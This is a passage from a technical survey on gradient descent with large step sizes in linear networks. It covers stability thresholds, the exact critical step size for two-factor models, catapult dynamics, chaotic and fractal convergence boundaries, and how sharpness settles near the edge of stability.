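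For a single unstable minimum, these lucky starts form a set of measure zero, so a random start has probability zero of falling in it. But the minima of a linear network form a continuum, and the union of uncountably many sets of measure zero can have positive measure. This happens when the step size is below the limit. On ½(1 − xy)², each stable minimum typically attracts only a curve of starting points, but together these curves fill a region of the plane. Nar and Sastry's stability condition does not address this problem.

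Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) resolve it in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, for any twice continuously differentiable loss. Their theorem assumes that every stationary point has either a direction of negative curvature or sharpness above 2/η. The proof has three steps.

1. The stable manifold theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, provides a small ball around each stationary point. All points whose iterates stay in the ball forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, because at least one direction is expanding. Such a surface has measure zero.
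2. These balls cover all the stationary points, and countably many of them are enough to do so.
3. A run that converges must enter one of these balls and never leave it again. Tracing the surfaces back through any number of steps gives all the starting points that converge. If each backward step turns sets of measure zero into sets of measure zero, the total is a countable union of such sets and also has measure zero.

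The theorem requires the condition on backward steps in step 3. It also requires that 1/η is not an eigenvalue of the Hessian at any stationary point, so that the update is locally invertible there. Ahn and colleagues assume both conditions, and Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar set out to prove them for minima of linear networks.

They begin with the geometry of the minima, which form a smooth manifold. If the hidden layers are wide enough and the target has full rank, the manifold's dimension is the number of weights minus the number of entries in the target. (In the two-weight example, the manifold is the hyperbola, and its dimension is 2 − 1 = 1.) Moving along the manifold leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each of the manifold's dimensions, and its other eigenvalues are positive. They then argue that each positive eigenvalue grows without bound as the weights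 go to infinity along the manifold. Since each is also continuous, it has a smallest value on the manifold, so if η is large enough, all the positive eigenvalues are above 2/η at every minimum.

For the backward steps, they use the determinant of I − ηH, where H is the Hessian. This determinant is a polynomial in the weights, so unless it is identically zero, it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the update is a locally invertible smooth map, which has the property that step 3 requires. Ahn and colleagues' theorem then gives a threshold η_E above which gradient descent converges to a minimum only from a set of initial weights of measure zero.

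### Which eigenvalue sets the threshold

A minimum is unstable if its largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use the smallest non-zero eigenvalue instead. They call a minimum weakly stable if this eigenvalue is at most 2/η, and define η_E as the step size above which no minimum is weakly stable. With one input and one output there is only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the two criteria agree, and the paper correctly finds η_E = 1 for ½(1 − xy)².

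With more inputs or outputs, the threshold based on the smallest eigenvalue is infinite. Take the identity matrix as a 2 × 2 target, with layers W_1 = diag(t, 1/t) and W_2 = diag(1/t, t). This is a minimum for every t > 0, and its non-zero eigenvalues are 2/t², t² + 1/t² (twice) and 2t². At t = 10 they range from 0.02 to 200, so the minimum is stable only for η below 0.01 but weakly stable up to η = 100. The smallest eigenvalue goes to zero as t grows, so for any η some minimum is weakly stable.

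The same example contradicts the claim that every positive eigenvalue grows without bound. Even the largest eigenvalue need not grow if the network has at least three layers and spare hidden units. For example, if W_1 = (1, 0)ᵀ, W_2 = diag(1, t) and W_3 = (1, 0), the weight t has no effect on the output, and the sharpness is 3 for every t.

The theorem still holds despite these errors, with a better threshold. It requires only a positive lower bound on the sharpness of the minima, which follows from Nar and Sastry's inequality. The determinant is also not identically zero. For three or more layers, it equals 1 at the origin because the Hessian is zero there. For two layers, multiplying one layer of a minimum by a suitable constant and dividing the other by the same constant moves every non-zero Hessian eigenvalue away from 1/η.

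That leaves the requirement that 1/η is not an eigenvalue at any minimum. It can fail in a matrix network, because the smaller eigenvalues vary along the manifold, but the argument can do without it. Near an unstable minimum, two points that differ only in the expanding directions move apart by at least a fixed factor at each step, so they cannot both stay in the ball forever. Each slice of the ball in those directions therefore contains at most one point that stays, and a set of this kind has measure zero. For whitened data and a network that can represent its target, gradient descent thus fails to converge to a minimum from almost every start once

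η > 2 / (Lσ₁^(2−2/L))

### Oscillation, divergence and unreached minima

The proof does not determine what such a run does instead. On ½(1 − xy)² with η = 1.1, gradient descent from (0.9, 0.9) approaches a period-two orbit, as in the first section, whereas from (2, 2) it moves to (−4.6, −4.6), then to (97, 97), and diverges. Ghosh and colleagues prove that bounded oscillations also occur in matrix networks when the step size is above the limit. Networks of depth 3 or more have saddles without negative curvature, and the theorem does not rule out convergence to them.

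A run stays bounded if it starts in a bounded region that gradient descent maps into itself. Ahn and colleagues attribute such regions to activation functions. They trained three networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a step size of 2/30 and cross-entropy loss. The tanh and ReLU networks converged, and the linear network diverged. Activations can therefore prevent divergence, but linear networks can also stay bounded, as in the period-two orbit at η = 1.1. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar leave open when such regions exist.

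When the step size is below the limit, a stable minimum exists, but gradient descent may not reach it. Ahn and colleagues' smallest example has two weights and a target of zero, so every point on either axis is a minimum, and at any step size the minima close enough to the origin are stable. They start from (13, 0.01) with η ≈ 0.027 on the halved loss. The nearby minimum has sharpness 169, which is above the stability threshold 2/η of about 75. The linear network diverges, but a version with a tanh activation moves along the valley to a minimum with sharpness close to 2/η.

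Gradient descent on linear networks can also leave one minimum and converge to another. Kamber and Parhi started it within 10⁻¹² of a minimum in a three-layer factorisation of a random 10 × 20 matrix. When the step size η exceeded 2 divided by the sharpness at that minimum, the run left the minimum and the loss spiked. The run then converged to a different minimum, unless the step was very large.

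With a good starting point, gradient descent can be guaranteed to converge at step sizes fairly close to the limit. If the target is symmetric and positive semidefinite and every layer starts at the identity, Nar and Sastry prove that gradient descent converges at a linear rate for η up to the smaller of 1/L and 1/(Lσ₁^(2−2/L)). When σ₁ is at least 1, this bound is half the flattest-minimum limit. If the target has a negative eigenvalue, gradient descent from the same start goes to the nearest positive semidefinite matrix, which is not a minimum, and reducing the step size does not help.

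The starting point also mattered when Mulayoff and Michaeli used stochastic gradient descent to train ReLU networks to remove noise from images of handwritten digits. The largest step size that converged fell roughly like 1/L when the networks started from the identity, as the linear theory predicts. It was smaller when they started from standard random weights, and those runs ended at sharper minima.

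## Two factors solved exactly

The small-step theorems cover step sizes well below the flattest-minimum limit, and the impossibility proofs cover those above it. For two-layer networks with one input and one output, theorists have also solved the range in between, with an exact formula for the largest step size at which gradient descent converges from almost any starting point.

The hidden layer can have any width. If u holds the weights of the first layer and v those of the second, a network that should map 1 to y has the loss

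½(u·v − y)²

where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. Wang and colleagues point out that regression on many one-dimensional data points leads to the same loss, with y equal to the least-squares slope, apart from an added constant and a factor that only rescales the step size. With one hidden unit and y = 1, this is the two-weight example again.

### From many weights to two numbers

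Write r = u·v − y for the error. The gradient is rv with respect to u and ru with respect to v, so one step gives

u′ = u − ηrv and v′ = v − ηru

Now let z = u·v and w = |u|² + |v|². Multiplying out u′·v′ gives

z′ = z − ηrw + η²r²z

The squared lengths become |u|² − 2ηrz + η²r²|v|² and |v|² − 2ηrz + η²r²|u|², which add up to

w′ = w − 4ηrz + η²r²w

Since r = z − y, the right-hand sides depend on the weights only through z and w. A network with a thousand hidden units therefore follows the same two equations as a network with one. At every minimum, w equals the sharpness, so the second equation describes how training moves towards flatter or sharper regions.

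Subtracting the squared lengths instead of adding them cancels the terms of order η:

|u′|² − |v′|² = (1 − η²r²)(|u|² − |v|²)

This identity also appeared in the first section, for two scalar weights. As long as |ηr| is between 0 and √2, each step shrinks the imbalance, so the imbalance approaches zero if the error persists. If |ηr| stays at 0.5, for example, about 6% of the imbalance is left after ten steps.

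With several hidden units, equal lengths do not guarantee a flat minimum, because u and v can point in different directions. Two vectors of length √2 at an angle of 60° have product 1 and sharpness 4, while the flattest minimum for y = 1 has sharpness 2. The full condition for balance is uuᵀ = vvᵀ, which holds only if u = ±v. Each step also multiplies uuᵀ − vvᵀ by 1 − η²r², so a persistent error removes this imbalance too.

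The sum and difference of the two vectors behave even more simply:

u′ + v′ = (1 − ηr)(u + v) and u′ − v′ = (1 + ηr)(u − v)

Training can stretch, shrink or flip these two vectors, but it cannot turn them in a new direction.

### Target zero and the catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, used a version of this recursion to explain why wide networks can train at step sizes that should make them diverge. In their simplest model the target is zero, the n hidden units start with standard Gaussian weights, and the output is f = u·v/√n. They follow f together with λ = w/n, which in this model is the neural tangent kernel, the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One step gives

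f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

If n goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, the terms with 1/n vanish. Then λ stays at its initial value λ₀ and each step multiplies the output by 1 − ηλ₀, so training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ₀, the usual step-size limit for a quadratic loss.

At finite width, the output grows in the same way until f² is comparable to n. If η is below 4/λ₀, the last factor in the second equation is negative, so λ then falls by a sizeable amount at each step. Once λ is below 2/η, the output shrinks and the loss goes to zero. The number of steps of growth is proportional to log n. For example, with n = 1,000 and η = 1.5, λ₀ is about 2, so the output roughly doubles at each step and takes about five steps to grow from 1 to √n ≈ 32.

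Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase. It lies between a lazy phase (η < 2/λ₀), in which λ hardly changes, and a divergent phase (η > 4/λ₀). *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the shift at 2/λ₀ to a phase transition, because the change becomes more abrupt as the width grows.

Lewkowycz and colleagues derived the upper limit 4/λ₀ for large widths. For a target of zero it holds at every width, and the equation for w proves it. With y = 0, z equals r, so

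w′ = w − ηr²(4 − ηw)

If ηw starts below 4, w falls at every step until the error is zero, so ηw stays below 4. Since w cannot become negative, its decreases have a finite sum, which is possible only if r² goes to zero.

If ηw starts above 4, w grows instead. w could stay bounded only if the error went to zero, but near zero error each step multiplies r by about 1 − ηw, which is below −3. The weights therefore diverge unless a step lands exactly on a minimum. This explains the run by Ahn and colleagues in the previous section, which started at (13, 0.01) with target zero. Its critical step size is 4/169, about 0.024, and they used 0.027.

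With several data points and nonzero targets, Lewkowycz and colleagues argue that the growing error lines up with the top eigenvector of the kernel and then obeys nearly the same equations. The upper limit on the step size depends on the activation function. In their experiments, ReLU networks trained at step sizes up to about 12/λ₀, three times the limit for the linear model. A Wide ResNet, an image classifier, reached its best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the catapult phase.

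### Nonzero targets and the balancing effect

A nonzero target adds a complication, because the flattest minimum then has sharpness 2|y| rather than zero. Wang and colleagues gave the first convergence proof for this case that allows steps above the local limit. For positive y, they prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every start if

η ≤ min{ 4/(w + 4y), 1/(3y) }

where w is the value at the start. Near a very unbalanced minimum, w is much larger than y and almost equal to the sharpness, so the first bound is close to 4 divided by the sharpness. That is about twice the step size at which the minimum loses stability.

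Their proof splits the run into two phases. In the first, the run leaves the sharp region, and w falls either at every step or at every other step. In the second, the run is near a flatter minimum, and they divide the neighbourhood into regions from which it eventually reaches one where the error shrinks steadily. At the end

w ≤ 2/η and |u − v|² ≤ 2/η − 2y

The second inequality follows from the first, because |u − v|² = w − 2z and z = y at a minimum. Wang and colleagues call this balancing.

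They also tested six step sizes from each of three unbalanced starts, with |v| = 1 and |u| = 9, 19 or 99. The three step sizes above the local limit brought the two lengths closer together, and larger steps brought them closer still. With these step sizes, the loss rose at times early in training. The three below the limit left the lengths almost unchanged, and the loss fell throughout.

In another run, with y = 1 and ten hidden units, the initial lengths were 18 and 0.09 and the step size was 0.0122. The distance |u − v| fell from 18.0 to 0.015, so the final sharpness was about 2.0002. Their theorem's upper bound on the sharpness, 2/η, is about 164 here, which is very loose for this run.

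Wang and colleagues extend the convergence proof to the best rank-one approximation of a multiple of the identity matrix, where u and v must also align. For general two-layer matrix factorisation, they prove only the balancing part: if gradient descent converges, then for almost every starting point the squared size of the weights is at most a constant divided by η.

### The exact critical step size

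Liang and Montúfar replaced these sufficient conditions with an exact one. For almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimum if η is below

η* = min{ 1/|y|, 8 / (w + √(w² − 16y(z − y))) }

and does not converge to any minimum if η is above it. This η* is the critical step size, with z and w taken at the start. For y = 0, the first term is infinite and the square root equals w, which leaves 8/(2w) = 4/w. In the scaling of Lewkowycz and colleagues this is 4/λ₀.

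The term 1/|y| is the step-size limit set by the flattest minimum. A run with a larger step size may still approach a period-two orbit. When the step size is below 1/|y|, the other term determines whether the run stays bounded.

The proof has a simple core. For η below 1/|y|, the condition that η is also below the second term is equivalent to g > 0, where

g = 4 + η²yr − ηw

Substituting the equations for z′ and w′ gives

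g′ = (1 + η²rz) g

The factor in brackets is 1 + (ηr)² + (ηy)(ηr), which is positive for every r because η|y| is below 1. So g never changes sign, and no run can cross the surface g = 0, which is an ellipsoid in weight space.

It remains to show that runs inside the ellipsoid converge. Liang and Montúfar use the denominator of the formula,

Q = w + √(w² − 16yr)

which is never less than 4|y| and equals twice the sharpness at a minimum. Points with the same Q lie on a straight line in the plane of r and w, namely w − 8yr/Q = Q/2. After one step, with the old value of Q kept in the formula, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side is

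½ηr²(ηQ − 8)(1 − 16y²/Q²)

Inside the ellipsoid, ηQ is below 8, so Q falls unless the error is already zero or Q has reached 4|y|. Gradient descent must therefore approach either the set of minima or the balanced weights with Q = 4|y|. Along those balanced weights, the recursion leads to the flattest minimum unless it starts at the saddle at the origin, and only a measure-zero set of initial weights leads to that saddle. Outside the ellipsoid, Q rises and the weights diverge unless a step lands exactly on a minimum.

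Q never rises in a convergent run, so the final sharpness is at most half the initial value of Q. The table compares the formula with the earlier bounds for y = 1 and one hidden unit.

| Start (u, v) | 2 / sharpness at the start | Bound of Wang and colleagues | Critical step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.40 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (2.2, 0.3) | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| (3, 0.34) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
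| (5, 5) | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

The local limit is too high from (0.9, 0.9), because the sharpness rises to at least 2 during training, and too low by a factor of three from (5, 5). The actual limit from (5, 5) is 0.083, which explains why the run from there with η = 0.3 diverged in the first section, while the run from (3, 0.34) with the same step size converged.

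When gradient descent starts right next to a minimum of sharpness S, the critical step size is the smaller of 1/|y| and 4/S. The minimum is stable up to η = 2/S. Between 2/S and the critical step size, gradient descent leaves the minimum and converges to a flatter one. This range of transient instability spans at most a factor of two in the step size, and less if S is below 4|y|. For example, if S = 3 and y = 1, the minimum loses stability at η = 0.67, and convergence ends at η = 1.

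### A run between the two limits

Take y = 1, u = 2.2 and v = 0.3. Then z = 0.66, r = −0.34 and w = 4.93, so the loss is 0.058. The sharpness at this point is 4.86, which gives a local limit of 2/4.86 ≈ 0.41. The critical step size is

8 / (4.93 + √(24.30 + 5.44)) = 8/10.38 ≈ 0.77

A step size of 0.6 lies between the two. The first step gives z′ = 0.66 + 1.006 + 0.027 = 1.693, so the network overshoots the target. The whole run goes as follows.

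| Step | u | v | uv | Loss | w | u² − v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.200 | 0.300 | 0.660 | 0.058 | 4.93 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 2.261 | 0.749 | 1.693 | 0.240 | 5.67 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 1.950 | −0.192 | −0.374 | 0.944 | 3.84 | 3.76 |
| 3 | 1.792 | 1.415 | 2.536 | 1.180 | 5.21 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.487 | −0.236 | −0.115 | 0.622 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.329 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.471 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 0.282 | 0.108 | 0.398 | 0.23 | 0.066 |
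| 8 | 0.749 | 0.723 | 0.542 | 0.105 | 1.08 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 1.014 | 0.997 | 1.011 | 0.00006 | 2.02 | 0.035 |

For the first four steps, the product jumps back and forth across the target, and the loss rises twentyfold. The large errors remove nearly all the imbalance. At step 3, ηr is 0.92, so the next step multiplies the imbalance by only 0.15. That step also happens to land close to the saddle at the origin. The weights then grow while staying nearly balanced, much as they would from a small initialization with a small step size, and converge to a minimum with sharpness 2.0003, below the stability threshold of 3.33.

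Q falls on every step, even those where w rises. It goes from 10.38 to 10.27, 9.90, 6.83 and then 4.53, moving towards its minimum of 4.

Repeating the run from the same start with other step sizes gives a final sharpness of 2.65 for η = 0.5, 2.04 for η = 0.7 and 2.12 for η = 0.75, so a larger step does not always lead to a flatter minimum.

### Chaos on the boundary

Much stranger behaviour appears close to the critical step size. On the ellipsoid itself g is zero, so ηw = 4 + η²yr. Substituting this into the recursion removes w, and s = ηr follows an equation of its own:

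s′ = s³ − 3s, with s between −2 and 2

Substituting s = 2 cos φ turns this into φ′ = 3φ, so each step triples the angle and any error in it. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of standard computer arithmetic, grows to order 1 in 34 steps.

This is a textbook form of chaos. Its topological entropy is log 3, which means that the number of distinguishable trajectories of N steps grows roughly as 3ᴺ. The entropy of gradient descent on the whole space of weights is therefore at least log 3 whenever η|y| is below 1. Liang and Montúfar also show that gradient descent has periodic orbits of every period under the same condition.

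Earlier proofs of chaos in gradient descent concerned losses with a single variable. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (Kong and Tao, 2020) studied losses with fine ripples on top of a smooth large-scale shape. When the step is too large to resolve the ripples, the iterates can settle into a statistical distribution rather than at a minimum, even though the algorithm is deterministic. Chen and colleagues found chaos in the cubic map from the first section. In the two-factor model, chaos on the boundary also affects runs that do converge.

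Gradient descent almost never starts exactly on the ellipsoid, but when it starts just inside, it follows the chaotic motion for a while before converging. Liang and Montúfar prove that every ball around a point of the ellipsoid, however small, contains a starting point that leads to a minimum of sharpness s for each s ≥ 2|y|, as well as starting points that lead to the saddle at the origin. Only a set of starting points of measure zero leads to minima with sharpness above 2/η. But if the starting point is chosen at random from the ball, the sharpness of the final minimum has a positive probability of falling in any given interval between 2|y| and 2/η.

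They illustrate this for y = 1 and η = 0.2 with 640,000 starting points, evenly spaced in a square of side 0.3 that crosses the boundary. (Their description omits the ½ from the loss, but the square crosses the boundary only if the loss includes it.) The final sharpness varies widely within the permitted range of 2 to 10, and the number of steps needed to converge also varies widely.

For one hidden unit, they also prove that if gradient descent keeps a continuous function of the weights constant from every starting point, that function has the same value for all weights. Gradient descent with a finite step therefore has no exact counterpart to the imbalance, which gradient flow conserves. The imbalance can still be nearly constant in a smaller region, such as near a stable minimum.

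### How the update folds the space of weights

The chaos comes from the shape of the cubic s³ − 3s. The cubic rises from −2 to 2 as s goes from −2 to −1, falls back to −2 at s = 1, and rises to 2 again at s = 2. Each step therefore stretches the interval [−2, 2] and folds it onto itself in three layers. Repeated stretching separates nearby points, while the folding keeps them inside the interval.

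Liang and Montúfar prove that the same folding occurs around the boundary. In the plane of z and w, every point with ηQ above 6 has exactly three predecessors, apart from degenerate cases at the edge of the plane. One has ηr below −1, one between −1 and 1, and one above 1.

Tracing predecessors from a minimum shows why a tiny region contains so many different outcomes. From any minimum, repeatedly taking the predecessor with ηr below −1 gives a sequence that converges to the same boundary point, where ηr = −2. This point is a fixed point of the two-number recursion, and it repels in every direction because small displacements grow by a factor of 9 per step along the boundary and by a factor of 5 − 2ηy across it. The points that eventually map to it are dense along the boundary. Any region that crosses the boundary therefore contains a start that passes close to this point and then follows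 the path to the chosen minimum.

Liang and Montúfar show that some of this structure extends to networks of any depth with polynomial activations and a polynomial loss. Removing a set of measure zero leaves pieces on which the gradient descent map covers its image evenly, like the layers of a folded sheet. Chaos also requires a boundary that the map preserves and a piece whose image contains the piece itself. They prove both properties only for two factors.

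### Weight decay makes the boundary fractal

So far, chaos affects which minimum a run reaches, but the boundary between convergence and divergence is a smooth ellipsoid. Weight decay changes this by adding the penalty (λ/2)(|u|² + |v|²) to the loss, where λ is now the penalty's strength. The penalty pulls all weights towards zero and removes the unbounded set of minima. If λ is below |y|, the only minima left are balanced, with |u|² = |v|² = |y| − λ.

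Liang and Montúfar prove that the boundary in the plane of z and w now consists of three distorted copies of itself, each of which consists of three copies, and so on. Their theorem requires λ to be at most 1/η − |y| and at most 1/(2η).

The boundary's roughness comes from thin spikes along which the region of convergence extends to infinity. Folding alone does not produce it, since without weight decay the boundary in this plane is a straight segment, even though it also consists of three shorter segments. When the target is zero and u and v are perpendicular, the error is zero and the penalty shrinks both vectors by the same factor at every step, so the run converges however long the vectors are. Runs also converge if they start with |u·v| below a bound that falls exponentially with w. The three-fold covering then copies this spike at ever smaller scales. Liang and Montúfar have proved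 the unbounded spike only for y = 0, but their plots show the same shape for other targets.

For η = 1, λ = 0.2 and y = 0.5, they estimate the fractal dimension of the boundary in the plane as 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. They counted the boxes needed to cover the boundary, with box widths from 1/4 to 1/256 of the picture, which is a fairly narrow range for such an estimate. This dimension means that if the starting point is known to within ε, the share of starting points whose outcome is uncertain shrinks like ε^0.751. Ten times more precision then reduces that share by a factor of 5.6, compared with 10 for a smooth boundary.

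The choice between minima becomes unpredictable as well. For positive y, training only rescales the initial vector u + v and sometimes flips its sign, so the run can only end at a positive or negative multiple of it. These two possible limits are the minima nearest to and farthest from the start. Which one the run reaches depends on whether the vector flips an even or an odd number of times, and both results occur near infinitely many points of the boundary. Gradient descent converges from almost every start if η is below 8/(4λ + Q), and below half that value it always goes to the nearest minimum.

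Other experiments have found fractal boundaries between step sizes that train successfully and those that diverge. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, varied training settings such as the step size and found a fractal boundary in every configuration tested, including a deep linear network. The boundaries stayed fractal over more than ten orders of magnitude in scale. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports a fractal boundary for a simple loss with a small periodic perturbation, using up to 2³² step sizes between 0 and 1.5. For one form of the perturbation, the boundary had a dimension of 0.837, compared with 1 for a whole line.

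The two-factor model behaves much more simply without weight decay. From almost every starting point, gradient descent converges for all step sizes below a single critical value and for none above it.

This simple behavior carries over to two-layer matrix networks only for special initial weights. Liang and Montúfar show that if the initial weights for different modes are orthogonal, as with multiples of the identity, each mode follows its own two-factor recursion, and the network's critical step size is the smallest of the modes' critical step sizes. For general initial weights, their plots show an irregular boundary even without weight decay, and with three layers the boundary already looks fractal.

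### Do large steps select flat minima?

The usual claim is partly true in this model. From almost every start, a run that converges with step size η ends at a sharpness of at most 2/η, so larger steps rule out more of the sharp minima. But near the critical step size, the final sharpness can be anywhere between 2|y| and 2/η. For y = 1 and a start next to a minimum with sharpness 100, the critical step size is 0.04, so just below it the final sharpness can be anything from 2 to about 50. Liang and Montúfar (ICLR 2026) conclude that near-critical step sizes create no simple bias toward flat, balanced or small-norm minima. They saw a similar loss of predictability in small networks trained on images.

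Liang and Montúfar's theorem shows that every interval of permitted sharpness has a positive probability, but not how large that probability is, and they leave the distribution of final minima as an open problem. Flat minima could still be by far the most common result. The runs above all ended in the lower half of the permitted range, and the run by Wang and colleagues ended almost exactly at the flattest minimum, but these are too few runs to settle the question.

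The chaos also occurs only at large step sizes. If η is below half of 8/Q, then |ηr| stays below 1 throughout training, so u + v and u − v keep their signs and the imbalance shrinks without changing sign. In the example with u = 2.2 and v = 0.3, this holds for step sizes up to 0.385, slightly below the local limit of 0.41.

All these results assume a constant step size. *Flatland* (ICML 2026) reports that adjusting the step size during training to keep it large can drive networks into extremely flat regions. This is consistent with the two-factor theorems, because a method that keeps raising η also keeps lowering the threshold 2/η.

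## Longer products of scalars: how oscillation can end in convergence

The model here has L scalar weights with product P = w_1⋯w_L, error r = P − 1 and loss ½r². With L = 2, a run that starts near a sharp minimum usually overshoots the stability threshold 2/η and ends at a minimum with sharpness far below it. With L ≥ 3, the oscillation can last for hundreds of steps and die out slowly, leaving the sharpness just below 2/η, much as Cohen and colleagues observed in nonlinear networks.

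### The imbalance between any two weights

The derivative of P with respect to w_i is P/w_i, so one step gives w_i′ = w_i − ηrP/w_i. Squaring this,

w_i′² = w_i² − 2ηrP + η²r²P²/w_i²

The middle term is the same for every weight and cancels when one square is subtracted from another. What remains is an identity that Kreisler and colleagues derive:

w_i′² − w_j′² = (w_i² − w_j²)(1 − η²r²P²/(w_i²w_j²))

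Here P/(w_iw_j) is the product of the other L − 2 weights. When L = 2, this product is 1 and the bracket reduces to 1 − η²r², as in the previous section. If two weights start equal, they stay equal.

The imbalance shrinks as long as |ηr| times the size of that product is between 0 and √2. Above √2, it changes sign and grows. For example, with weights (6, 0.1, 0.4) and η = 0.4, the error is −0.76 and the bracket for the two small weights is about −2.3, so their imbalance goes from −0.15 to 0.35. This happens even though the step size is below 2/3, the limit at the flattest minimum.

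The identity also shows that small weights become equal quickly, while the imbalance between large and small weights shrinks slowly. From the same weights with η = 0.2, one step leaves 17% of the imbalance between the two small weights, but more than 99% of the imbalance between the large weight and either small one.

### The sharpness that gradient flow would reach

Gradient flow changes all the squares w_i² at the same rate, −2rP. Starting from weights with a positive product, it ends at a minimum where the squares are w_i² + s, with one shift s that brings the product to 1. The sharpness of that minimum is

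φ = 1/(w_1² + s) + ⋯ + 1/(w_L² + s)

Kreisler and colleagues call φ the gradient flow solution sharpness, or flow sharpness. It is the sharpness training would end at if the step size dropped to almost zero now. It depends only on the imbalances, whereas the loss and the ordinary sharpness also depend on P. When a run jumps back and forth across the set of minima, P, the loss and the sharpness all swing widely, but the imbalances only shrink, and φ falls with them.

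Kreisler and colleagues prove this for starting weights that meet three conditions for some bound B > 1:

- The product P is between 0 and B.
- From any point on the same gradient flow path with a product between 0 and B, one gradient step again gives a product between 0 and B.
- φ is at most 2√2/η, which is about 1.41 times the stability threshold.

Gradient descent then stays in the set of weights that meet these conditions, and φ never increases. The set is non-empty whenever some minimum has sharpness below 2/η.

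### A run with four weights

With L = 4 and η = 0.4, the threshold is 5 and the flattest minimum has sharpness 4. Two weights start at x = 1.6 and two at y = 0.6. The weights within each pair stay equal, so the flow sharpness is 2√((x² − y²)² + 4), which is 5.95 at the start. The conditions hold with B = 1.27.

| Step | x | y | Product | Loss | Sharpness | Flow sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
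| 0 | 1.600 | 0.600 | 0.922 | 0.0031 | 5.10 | 5.95 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.648 | 1.100 | 0.0050 | 7.06 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 1.591 | 0.580 | 0.852 | 0.0109 | 4.38 | 5.94 |
| 6 | 1.547 | 0.511 | 0.625 | 0.0703 | 2.18 | 5.85 |
| 7 | 1.608 | 0.694 | 1.247 | 0.0304 | 8.61 | 5.80 |
| 20 | 1.472 | 0.579 | 0.725 | 0.0378 | 2.79 | 5.42 |
| 21 | 1.526 | 0.716 | 1.195 | 0.0190 | 7.51 | 5.40 |
| 40 | 1.426 | 0.637 | 0.824 | 0.0154 | 3.48 | 5.16 |
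| 41 | 1.467 | 0.728 | 1.139 | 0.0096 | 6.60 | 5.15 |
| 60 | 1.409 | 0.667 | 0.884 | 0.0067 | 3.93 | 5.05 |

The error grows for six steps, then settles into a slowly narrowing oscillation. The sharpness crosses the threshold of 5 at every step, while the flow sharpness falls steadily, dropping below 5 at around step 80 and leveling off at about 4.955.

### Why the flow sharpness cannot rise

The proof sorts the weights by size before and after a step and compares the gaps between neighbouring squared weights. If no gap has grown, the new weights are at least as balanced as the old ones.

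The identity gives this result if the two largest terms η²r²P²/(w_i²w_j²) add up to at most 2. These terms come from pairing the smallest weight with the second and third smallest. The two smallest weights may then swap order, but no gap grows.

For P below 1, the sum of the two terms is largest at the end of the flow path, where P = 1 and the numbers 1/w_i² add up to φ. If the smallest weight contributes a share α of φ, the others contribute at most (1 − α)φ, and the sum of the two terms is at most η²α(1 − α)φ². Since α(1 − α) never exceeds ¼, the limit φ ≤ 2√2/η keeps this sum at or below 2. For P above 1, the conditions on the starting point ensure that no weight changes sign, which keeps each term below 1.

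If the gaps don't grow, φ cannot increase. Gradient flow preserves the gaps, so the minimum it would reach from the new weights has gaps no larger than those at the old minimum. The weights at both minima have product 1, so their logarithms have the same sum, and the logarithms at the new minimum are no more spread out than at the old one (in the sense of majorisation). The sum of 1/w_i² is a symmetric convex function of these logarithms, so it cannot increase when they become less spread out.

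### Why the run stops close to the threshold

φ could keep falling until it reached its value at the flattest minimum, so its decrease alone does not explain why the run ends near 2/η. To explain this, Kreisler and colleagues compare gradient descent with a simpler process that makes the same change to P but keeps all imbalances fixed. With φ fixed, this process is a map of the single number P. If φ is slightly below 2/η, P converges to 1 when it starts nearby. If φ is above 2/η, P settles into a periodic orbit or moves chaotically.

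Real gradient descent follows this map closely while φ slowly decreases. In a run with weights starting at (12.5, 12.5, 0.05, 0.05) and η = 0.01, the products nearly coincided with the periodic points of the frozen map at each value of φ. As φ approaches 2/η, these orbits shrink to the point P = 1. The error has therefore almost vanished by the time φ reaches that threshold, and without an error the imbalances stop shrinking.

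Their second theorem makes the last part rigorous. Suppose a run that meets the earlier conditions has reached φ = (2 − δ)/η, with δ at most 0.4 and a loss of at most δ²/200. Then φ never falls below (2/η)(1 − δ), the loss goes to zero exponentially and the weights converge. The proof shows that φ can fall in one step by at most a multiple of the loss, which shrinks geometrically, so the total fall is small.

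The theorem does not guarantee that the loss is small when φ crosses the threshold, and sometimes it is not. Kreisler and colleagues give an example with η = 0.2 and initial weights (2.572, 2.572, 0.656, 0.656). The first step takes φ from 13.0 to 8.6, past the threshold of 10, but raises the loss from 1.7 to 5.1. The large error keeps shrinking the imbalance, and after two more steps φ is 4.8. The run ends at a sharpness of about 4.77, less than half the threshold. These initial weights do not meet the conditions of the first theorem, because the small weights change sign at the first step.

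### The path to the threshold when steps are small

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already analysed the paired four-weight model in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* and found the shape of the path. Their first coordinate, b = xy − 1, measures the error. Their second, a, is √(x² − y²) minus its value at the minimum whose sharpness is 2/η. It is positive when the run is on the sharp side of that threshold.

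Since b changes sign at nearly every step, they look at two steps at a time. For small η,

a″ ≈ a − 4η^(3/2) b²

b″ ≈ b + 8√η ab − 16b³

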